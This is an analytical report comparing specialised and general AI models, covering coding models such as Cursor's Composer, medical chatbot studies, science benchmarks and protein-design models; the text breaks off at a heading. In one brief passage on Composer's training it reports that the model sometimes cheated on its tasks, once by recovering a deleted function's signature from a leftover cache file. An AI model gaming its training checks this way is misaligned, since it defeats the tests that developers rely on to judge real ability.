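Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on general tasks by 16 points and Qwen's by 3. Llama also got worse at medicine and law, the fields it was supposed to learn. Its score for identifying the holdings of court cases rose from 52 to 76, but its score on multiple-choice law questions fell from 68 to 46, so a developer who tested only the first skill would have thought the training had succeeded.

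Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. Cao and colleagues copied one block of weights in each chosen layer, once for medicine and once for law, and trained a router to tell the fields apart using 256 examples of each kind of text. While training on law, they updated only the law copy and the router. General questions could still go to the unchanged original block. The drawback is that each added field requires more memory, even though the model uses only two experts at a time.

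These are small models, and a much larger one may forget less. Cursor's pretraining mix was not entirely code, and its reinforcement learning included a term that discourages the model from drifting too far, both of which should limit forgetting. But Cursor's published benchmark scores for Composer 2 all concern software, so they don't measure what the model lost. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said the model "won't help you do your taxes", according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

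### When to split one model into several

A developer who wants specialists in several fields can instead copy the whole model and train each copy separately. The difficulty is deciding when to make the copies. Training a copy on its own field's text helps it more than training on mixed text does, but mixed training before the copies are made helps every specialist.

Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied how to divide training between a shared model and specialists. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning. If the shared model trains on D tokens and each of the 16 specialists then trains on D′ more, training uses D + 16D′ tokens in total. Splitting becomes worthwhile when one more specialist token would lower the loss in its own field by over 16 times as much as one more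 shared token would lower the average loss across fields.

To predict the best moment, they extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D_k^α₁ + cD^α₂) + B / N^κ

N is again the number of weights, D_k is the number of tokens from the specialist's field, and the other new symbols, apart from E_Δ, are fitted constants. Both kinds of training reduce the same data penalty, and c helps set how much a shared token counts. E_Δ is an extra penalty for a model too small to learn every field at once, and it shrinks as the model grows or specialises. After fitting the formula to models with up to 1.3 billion weights, the team predicted the loss of models twice that size with an average error of 0.012.

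A toy experiment that trained a tiny model to memorise two phone books of 80,000 entries each shows why capacity matters. If the books were identical, splitting never helped. If they shared half their entries or none, and the training budget was limited, accuracy was highest when 20% to 40% of the computation went to shared training. Accuracy collapsed when the shared portion was much larger, because one small model could not hold both books.

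On real text, a model with 1.3 billion weights and a budget of about 720 billion tokens did best with 340 billion tokens of shared training, which left roughly 24 billion for each of the 16 specialists. These specialists beat a single model of the same size by 1.5% to 2% on general question-answering tests. Specialists with 2.7 billion weights beat a single model with 6.7 billion by 0.6%, but together they hold about 43 billion weights, so they need more than six times as much memory as the single model.

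Seto and colleagues also calculate that a single model would sometimes need 50 times as much data to match the specialists' loss. This figure is much larger than 2% because adding data brings diminishing returns, so even a slight advantage takes much more data to match.

As the training budget grew, the best amount of shared training rose in tokens but fell as a share of the budget. Better specialists therefore needed more general training, which makes specialisation a poor substitute for scaling. Cursor did not have to do this general training itself because it started from Kimi, which Moonshot had already trained. Cursor estimates that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 came after the Kimi base. That share may also matter for the legal status of modified models. Seto and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, so we can't use their formula to judge whether 85% was sensible.

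### When a small specialist pays

Cursor launched Composer 2 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* puts the input price at about a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's. Sanger credited the model's narrow focus, but Kimi was already cheap to run. The training enabled it to do work that had required a more expensive model, without making it any smaller. Pricing decisions also matter. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*, Composer 1.5, released a month earlier and also built for coding, cost seven times as much.

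Cost per task is a more informative measure than price per token because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In the Artificial Analysis tests, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.14 at its highest setting. Composer took 6.7 minutes on average, while the newer Opus 4.8 took 17.7 minutes at its highest setting and 8.8 at medium. At a saving of $3.70 per task, a company that spent $10 million building such a model would recover the money after about 2.7 million tasks. Cursor has enough customers to reach that number, but a hospital or law firm might not.

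Private data is another reason to specialise. Seto and colleagues point out that a developer can use shareable data for the common stage and keep sensitive data for one specialist, so that the other models are never trained on it. Cursor has records of how programmers work with its agents. It trains Composer using customers' interactions as a reward signal, and releases improved versions several times a day.

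A company with its own model also depends less on its competitors. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November 2026, then temporarily extended that access without giving an end date.

The work continues after release. As Composer improved, it began to solve most of its training tasks and had little left to learn from them. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for version 2.5 as for version 2. In some, an agent deleted a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, so Cursor also had to monitor the training.

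A developer that moves to a better base model with a different design has to repeat both stages, because the changes that training made to Kimi's weights can't be transferred. The data, practice tasks and tests do carry over, and they may be the more durable investment. Meanwhile, general models are getting cheaper. In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI company formerly called xAI, released Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, four times Composer's input price and less than two and a half times its output price.

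Grok 4.5 was a move away from specialisation. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist, but it trained Grok 4.5 on a broader mix that included science and office work. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a still larger general model for coding, documents and research. Cursor said in July that it would keep releasing models of Composer's size, so the specialist is now a cheaper option alongside a general model.

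## Do specialised models outperform current general ones?

A researcher may want to know whether specialising a model improved it, while a buyer wants to know whether the specialised product beats the best general model on sale. The answers can differ, as with Composer 2, which beat its base model but not GPT-5.4.

To isolate the effect of specialisation, a study has to hold the underlying model, inference compute and date constant. A specialised product may lose only because its underlying model is weak. A model that reasons for longer or runs more searches usually answers better. General models also improve so fast that a few months can reverse a ranking. A buyer does not need to hold the underlying model constant, but still needs a test that compares products from the same date at a similar cost.

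### Clinicians preferred general models in a hospital study

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature and giving the relevant passages to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

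The study's *Peer Review File* (2026) describes three tests. The first was 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores free-text answers against rubrics. The third was 100 queries that clinicians had sent to the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that both clinical tools did worse than the general models on all three tests.

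In the third test, 12 clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians scored each answer. The test also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears with search results.

| System | Average score | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
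| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The gaps are less than half a point, but all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), though most disagreements were by a single point.

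OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That seems too generous. If the average weights the four qualities equally, a clarity score of 3.52 would have raised OpenEvidence's average only to 3.41, still below all three general models. In optional notes on low-scoring answers, clinicians described 13 of its answers as disorganised, but also 15 as incomplete and 12 as leaving out something critical for safety.

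The six systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or invented facts. With 100 queries, the study could easily have missed a difference in errors this rare.

### What the critics got right

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, tested older general models and included no evaluation by clinicians. A reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was grading the answers, and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. The researchers added an evaluation by clinicians and replaced the single grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models being compared, and the reviewer replied that the grading was still partly circular. The researchers then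 agreed to treat the clinicians' scores as their main evidence.

Another objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, made this central to his criticism. The objection is a good reason to discount those two tests, but it can't explain the clinicians' scores, because the hospital's queries had never been public.

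The researchers collected some of the clinical tools' answers to the public tests between September and November 2025, but collected the general models' answers in February 2026. Only the clinicians' test controls for date, because the researchers queried every system for it in February 2026.

No test in the study controls for inference compute or the underlying model. The researchers accessed the general models through programming interfaces, with web search switched on, but typed each question into the clinical tools' websites by hand because the companies offered no programming interface. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the researchers refused, arguing that clinicians have to use whatever format the product gives. That argument is reasonable for someone deciding which product to buy, but the researchers also acknowledge that they don't know how the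 clinical products are built, which makes it hard to say why those products did worse. They narrowed their conclusion to "particular tasks".

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company alleged that the researchers had asked it for an interface to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Oermann replied that his team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the test because the researchers had released only sample queries. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, thought that this kind of rating favours the more fluent general models, but she considered the clinicians' test one of the most convincing parts of the study.

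### OpenEvidence won on its own users' questions

Three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence asked other researchers to run a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. For questions in their own specialty, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the better one on five measures. A system's score is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so one that wins 50 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30 scores +30.

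| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's highest score, +38.8, was for source quality. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 OpenEvidence citations and found no confirmed fabrications, but they did not check whether the sources supported the answers.

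Feng and colleagues used all four systems through APIs and gave the general models web search, so access was more even than in the NYU study. They did not match the underlying models or inference compute, and they gave the general models little guidance on how to answer clinical questions. Answer length may also have affected the scores, since every system scored higher on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

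OpenEvidence's involvement is a bigger concern. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% finished the survey. The questions also came from OpenEvidence's users, who may tend to ask it the kinds of question it answers well. However, it also came first on 187 HealthBench questions, which its users had not written. Its accuracy score there was only +14.1.

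Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro (NYU used a preview version). Gemini beat OpenEvidence in one and lost in the other, so newer general models alone can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or the result may depend on which questions researchers choose and how they ask doctors to judge the answers. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short, while those in the second study were much longer.

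A third test, by ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford doctors, used more than 1,000 questions drawn from real requests for specialist advice rather than from a hospital's or company's chatbot queries. It measured how often the answers could cause serious harm. According to Palmer, four clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation. This is the best evidence that a clinical product can be the better choice, because the researchers chose the questions themselves. However, the test did not include UpToDate, and it compared whole products, so the figures don't show which part of the design reduced the errors.

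OpenEvidence has since introduced a more powerful model, Darwin, as a research preview. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that in the company's own tests, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, missing two questions. A hospital can't decide which model to buy based on a two-question difference. Nadler had told Palmer in July that researchers who wanted access to OpenEvidence could not use multiple-choice benchmarks.

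### General models led in laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. A question might ask what a spectrum or microscope image shows and which conclusions the evidence supports. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, first released the benchmark in August and later added models from October.

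The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best science model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%. A laboratory choosing among these models would have good reason to pick a leading general one.

We can learn much less about specialisation from the averages. All four science models belong to the Intern family, while the general group includes the leading companies' most capable models, several at their highest reasoning settings. Han and colleagues warn that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size, training or inference settings. Inference settings can matter a great deal. With web search and a tool for running code, Qwen3.8 Flash's score rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, a gain equal to almost three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

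The science models may also have been trained in the wrong skill. The most common error was misreading fine detail in images, and a model can learn a lot of chemistry without getting better at reading a value off a graph.

### Small models allow a cleaner comparison

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. The two models have the same design and number of weights. Keng and Sun took each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so neither model could benefit from reasoning for longer.

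In one test, the models were given a medical term from a patient's record and had to pick its correct definition from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the other test, they had to judge whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

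On the second test, UltraMedical got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right. In 367 of them, it had labelled an ordinary term, such as "tablet", as jargon. Keng and Sun traced these errors to parts of the network that both models share but that UltraMedical relies on too heavily. Adjusting the influence of the network's parts raised UltraMedical's score to 56.1%, still below the general model's.

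This result is a reason not to assume that medical training improves every medical skill. It is weak evidence that such training generally makes models worse, because Keng and Sun tested only one pair of small models, and the cause may be UltraMedical's particular training data or method. They tried to train their own version to check this, but could not produce a reliable one. Judging which words will confuse a patient is also a fairly marginal skill for a medical model.

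*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) found clearer benefits. The researchers selected 7.3 million medical documents from German web pages and continued the pretraining of three general models on them. This weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers merged each model with its original by blending their weights. The table gives average scores on four German medical tests.

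| Model | Original | Specialised and merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 71.9 | 74.9 |

Each row compares versions of the same underlying model at the same size, so these gains are good evidence that the training worked. Specialisation also roughly halved the gap between Qwen and the original 24-billion-weight model. When GPT-4.1-mini compared the two models' written answers, Qwen's win rate rose from 9% to 31%.

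Doll and colleagues call the specialised 7-billion-weight models "competitive", but a model that wins 31% of the time usually loses, even if it needs only about a third of the computation per token. All the general models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not show how a specialised model would compare with current general models.

Some of the damage also did not appear in the test scores. The specialised Mistral model with 7 billion weights mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before the training. The largest model gained three points on the tests, yet the AI judge rated the original model's written answers as better.

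### A survey's sweeping claim has little behind it

*Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that specialised models in healthcare, finance, law, engineering and mathematics now "consistently outperform" general ones, but that sentence has no citation. The survey's summary table lists 24 entries by year, name and field, but gives no scores. One entry is GLM-4.5, which the survey describes as general-purpose, and another is a technique for saving memory. Many of the results it does report compare a model with an older or simpler baseline. All four authors work at Xiaoduo AI, and the survey recommends specialised training for customer service in online shopping.

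The survey's best-known examples are from 2023. BloombergGPT, a financial model with 50 billion weights, set records for identifying names in financial text and judging its tone, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 set one on medical licensing questions. We can't infer from those records how specialised models compare with the general models of 2026.

In law, the upcycling experiment by Cao and colleagues produced small models that outperformed their base models, but it does not show how they would compare with a leading general model.

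### When specialisation has helped

Specialised training has helped most when it added something the model lacked. In the German study, the two smaller models gained more than six points and the largest only three, probably because the largest already had more medical knowledge. Cursor likewise trained Composer on a workflow and set of tools that Kimi had not been trained on in that form.

The training also has to preserve what the model could already do. To do this, the German researchers merged each specialised model with its original, and Cao and colleagues used upcycling.

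If a buyer can't use the best general model, a specialised model can be the right choice even if it performs worse than that model. Doll and colleagues say that German data protection rules push hospitals towards models they can run on their own computers. Such a hospital may be choosing between a small specialised model and a small general one, and the German results suggest that the specialised model can outperform the general one.

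Specialised products have done best on tests that resemble the work they were designed for. OpenEvidence led on its own users' questions, especially on the quality of its sources, and clinical products made fewer dangerous omissions in the ARISE test. But Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

Some doctors already use specialised and general models for different tasks. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model when he wants a second opinion on a difficult case.

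## How long does a specialised model keep its lead?

A specialised model usually starts with an advantage because its developer gives a recent general model extra training. The next general model may erase that advantage. In early 2026, OpenAI's general model nearly caught up with its specialised coding model within about a month, but general models are still far behind specialised ones at predicting protein shapes.

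These are some of the main comparisons from 2026. OpenAI reported all of them except the one on mutations.

| Date | Test | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Command-line work | GPT-5.3-Codex: 77.3% | GPT-5.2: 62.2% |
| March | Command-line work | GPT-5.3-Codex: 77.3% | GPT-5.4: 75.1% |
| April | Bioinformatics | GPT-Rosalind: 75.1% | GPT-5.4: 73.2% |
| June | Laboratory procedures | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 63.2% | GPT-5.5: 55.8% |
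| Mid-2026 | Effects of mutations | VenusREM: 0.523 | Best general model: 0.406 |
| October | Medicinal chemistry | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 28.9% | GPT-6 Astra's weights: 49.6% |
| November | Protein design | RFdiffusion: 27.8% | Unreleased OpenAI model: 43.7% |
| November | Protein structure prediction | ESMFold2: 0.93 | Unreleased OpenAI model: 0.38 |

### OpenAI merged its coding models into the general line

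Until March 2026 OpenAI had a separate series of coding models named after Codex, its coding agent. According to Verdent (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February and was the first model to combine the training behind the Codex series with that behind the general GPT-5 models. OpenAI never released a version 5.3 of its general reasoning model (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*). The next version, GPT-5.4, included the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex.

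GPT-5.3-Codex, the specialised model, kept little of its lead once GPT-5.4 launched. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test in the table, GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.2 by 15 points but GPT-5.4 by only two. It was still cheaper per token. LLM Reference's *Codex Models by OpenAI* lists it at $1.75 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.4 launched at $2.50.

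GPT-5.3-Codex was never very narrow, which probably made the merger easier. It matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations, and far outscored it at operating a desktop computer from screenshots (74.0% to 47.3%). About nine points of that gap came from a change in test conditions, a new setting that kept the screenshots at full resolution.

OpenAI does not seem to have gone back to separate coding models. In May 2026, its *Codex Models* page used the general GPT-5.5 in its example of setting a default model. In September, Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported that Codex had gained two more general models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding coding as well as for reasoning and professional work. LLM Reference's page still featured GPT-5.3-Codex in mid-October. OpenAI has, however, made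 specialised models for the related field of security, with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April (mentioned in The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and later GPT-6 Cyber.

The general model caught up because OpenAI gave it the specialised model's abilities, presumably by reusing much of the same training. A company that owns both models can do this at any time. Cursor had no leading general model of its own when it built Composer 2, so it had more reason to keep developing a specialised model.

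### In life sciences, a new general model added more than extra training

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it solved 75.1% of the problems in BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, on the first attempt, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4. It also beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as searching the literature and designing experiments. This small lead may not come from the biology training, because according to The Indian Express, OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind on its newest internal models, which may already have been better than GPT-5.4.

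The second version allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The score rose from 55.8% to 63.2% on Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can link changes in a laboratory procedure to their results. The gains in medicinal chemistry (the design of drug molecules) and genomics were much smaller, according to figures from Aesop Academy (2026). The specialised model also used 7% fewer tokens in medicinal chemistry and 31% fewer in genomics, so the saving may have mattered more to some customers than the gain in accuracy.

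OpenAI had also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, which could account for some of the gains. The specialised model did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of virology, a subject it had not been specifically trained on.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October without the extra training, and it still easily beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in which questions it will answer and who may use it.

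| Test | Specialising GPT-5.5 (June) | Moving to GPT-6 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 → 27.5 (+2.4) | 28.9 → 49.6 (+20.7) |
| Genomics | 20.4 → 21.6 (+1.2) | 16.7 → 37.7 (+21.0) |
| Laboratory procedures | 55.8 → 63.2 (+7.4) | – |
| Tasks from working scientists | – | 44.0 → 61.3 (+17.3) |

OpenAI must have changed the tests or the settings between the June and October columns, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scores 27.5% in medicinal chemistry and 21.6% in genomics in the first, but 28.9% and 16.7% in the second. The October scores come from the highest reasoning budget that OpenAI tried, and the genomics test used a configuration that customers don't get. Still, these changes moved GPT-Rosalind-5.5's scores by no more than five points, while the new general model added about 20.

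The reason GPT-6 was so much better is less clear. OpenAI added no biology training for GPT-Rosalind-6, but it may already have put the earlier Rosalind training data into GPT-6, much as it had merged coding into GPT-5.4. In that case, the specialised training would still be in use, as part of the general model. A fair test would be to give GPT-6 Astra the extra training that GPT-5.5 received and measure how much it improves.

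General models also improved quickly when OpenAI tested them on equal terms. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published in November, introduces a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems on which GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 83.3% at the same reasoning setting. (GPT-Rosalind-6 has Astra's weights and scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, so the two tests must differ in content or scoring.)

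GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came out on 3 June, and GPT-6 Astra was available by late September. The extra training therefore gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a lead of less than four months on the abilities that OpenAI measured.

### General models can design proteins but not predict their shapes

To design a protein, scientists first choose a three-dimensional shape, then find a sequence of amino acids (the protein's chemical building blocks) that should fold into it. They then use separate software to predict which candidates are worth making in a laboratory. Specialised models exist for each step.

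General models were poor at this kind of work in 2024, when Chen, Stanton and colleagues published *Generalists vs. Specialists*. They noted that language models needed a lot of computation and struggled to satisfy precise constraints, while the specialised solver LaMBO-2 was efficient and easier to control.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could now work on a range of protein tasks using only reasoning and ordinary coding tools. When researchers specified how many coils or strands a small protein should contain, an unreleased research model followed the instruction almost perfectly.

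The same model did well against specialised models. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports scores for 30 challenges from MotifBench, in which a model has to build a protein around a given structural feature. In a preliminary analysis, 43.7% of the research model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. On 200 challenges that specified a protein's overall shape, the research model scored 18.9%, about the same as the specialised Proteina's 17.1%. GPT-6.2, the version OpenAI has released, scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

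OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 small proteins based on shapes that GPT-6.2 had designed for five targets. Of these, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, and 18 of those 35 were for the same target. The original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

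In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 itself wrote the sequences for small proteins of known shape. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports that 123 of these proteins bound, and that 38 of those shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model was not just recalling sequences from its training data. Outside scientists find that claim hard to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data it used.

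General models did far worse at the reverse problem, predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence. Researchers score a prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the real structure, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and the unreleased model 0.38, while the specialised model ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

This gap between designing and predicting probably has to do with how many answers count as correct. A designer can pick from a huge number of shapes, including regular ones that are easy to describe with geometry and code. A model predicting the structure of a natural protein has to find one particular shape, which is often irregular.

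Specialised models also led in predicting how mutations affect proteins. The usual test is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of altered proteins. A model ranks the altered versions of a protein from best to worst, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best general model scored 0.406 on PG-LLM, a mid-2026 benchmark for general models, well below the 0.523 of the specialised model VenusREM.

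Those general models predate GPT-6. OpenAI's November tests included ranking the effects of sequence changes, and the company says its latest models match or beat specialists on most of the tasks it tried, so the gap may have narrowed. But the specialists have improved too. In September, *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) introduced VenusREM2, another specialist, which took the lead from VenusREM. It scored 0.576 on single mutations, compared with 0.534 for VenusREM, and 0.473 on proteins with five or more mutations, compared with 0.368.

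### The bitter lesson is about methods

The best-known argument for general approaches is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. In chess, programs built around the understanding of strong players lost to programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing later happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but then holds progress back, while search and learning keep improving as computers do.

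GPT-Rosalind fits fairly well with the common view that general models will replace specialised ones, because a new general model improved on it by far more than it had improved on its own base model. The coding models are weaker support, because GPT-5.4 caught up after OpenAI applied what it had learned from building a specialist.

But Sutton was writing about methods, and a specialised model can use a general method. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from a large body of data. OpenAI's protein model of January 2025, GPT-4b micro, also learned from protein sequences from many species and data about how proteins interact, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research*. While developing it, OpenAI found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do. If Sutton is right, a protein model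 that keeps learning from more data with more computation could stay ahead of general models for a long time.

OpenAI's test of DNA design shows a simple method competing with a model that has a great deal of biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to write DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. OpenAI compared its results with those of Ledidi, a free program that starts with a sequence and repeatedly makes changes that a scoring model predicts will strengthen the binding. OpenAI had decided that beating Ledidi 80% of the time would count as significant ability, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of that. Ledidi is specialised, but it works by search, one of the two methods Sutton recommended.

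The bitter lesson also has no timetable. Sutton expected general methods to win eventually, so a specialised model that leads in 2026 does not refute him, and a drug company can't use his argument to decide whether to buy one this year.

### Unusual data and private measurements protect a lead

General models catch up fastest where the work consists of text or something like it. Program code is text, and so are most of the papers and procedures that GPT-Rosalind handles. Protein sequences can also be written as strings of letters, and specialised models have begun to lose their lead there. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, summarising a report in *Nature*, describes a test in which Xinming Tu of the company Phylo asked general models to predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised models trained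 on large collections of protein sequences.

VenusREM2 uses a protein's sequence along with two other kinds of data: its three-dimensional structure and records of how it has varied during evolution. VespaG, a specialised model that uses only the sequence, scored 0.456 on single mutations, 0.12 lower than VenusREM2. The two models also differ in other ways, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

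Unpublished measurements also give specialised models an advantage, because a general model can't have learned from them. In OpenAI's November chemistry test, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules from drawings, but only about half for predicting laboratory measurements and choosing which compounds to pursue. OpenAI drew the problems from published research and can't rule out that the models had already seen some of it, so they might do worse on a company's unpublished compounds. Astra's weaknesses suggest that a drug company with years of its own results could train a specialist on the measurements it predicts poorly, though OpenAI did not test such a specialist.

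AlphaFold has been useful for much longer than any of the GPT-Rosalind models. Its free database has more than 200 million predicted structures, according to Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold*. The latest version of AlphaFold also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Some researchers told *Nature* that general models may overtake it one day. Martin Pačesa, who studies protein structures at the University of Zurich, thinks specialised models will stay ahead on most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI*.

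A general model can use a specialist without outperforming it. OpenAI's free research plugin for Codex connects general models to AlphaFold and dozens of other tools and databases. Joy Jiao, who leads the company's life-science research, says protein design still needs specialised systems at key stages. Combining the two can also outperform specialists alone. *Rank-and-Reason* (February 2026) reported a score of 0.551 on ProteinGym, above the previous best of 0.518, for a system in which a language-model agent adjusts the weight given to different specialised predictions.

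## How much of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model?

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness can connect a general model to AlphaFold, which lets the model do new work without any change to its weights. It can also check the model's work, restart failed attempts and divide a job among several copies of the model.

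Researchers can separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, called a harness, by running one model in several harnesses or several models in one harness. In a Microsoft study published in October 2026, the same harness raised three models' accuracy on hard medical cases by about 4, 15 and 23 percentage points.

### What a harness adds and what it costs

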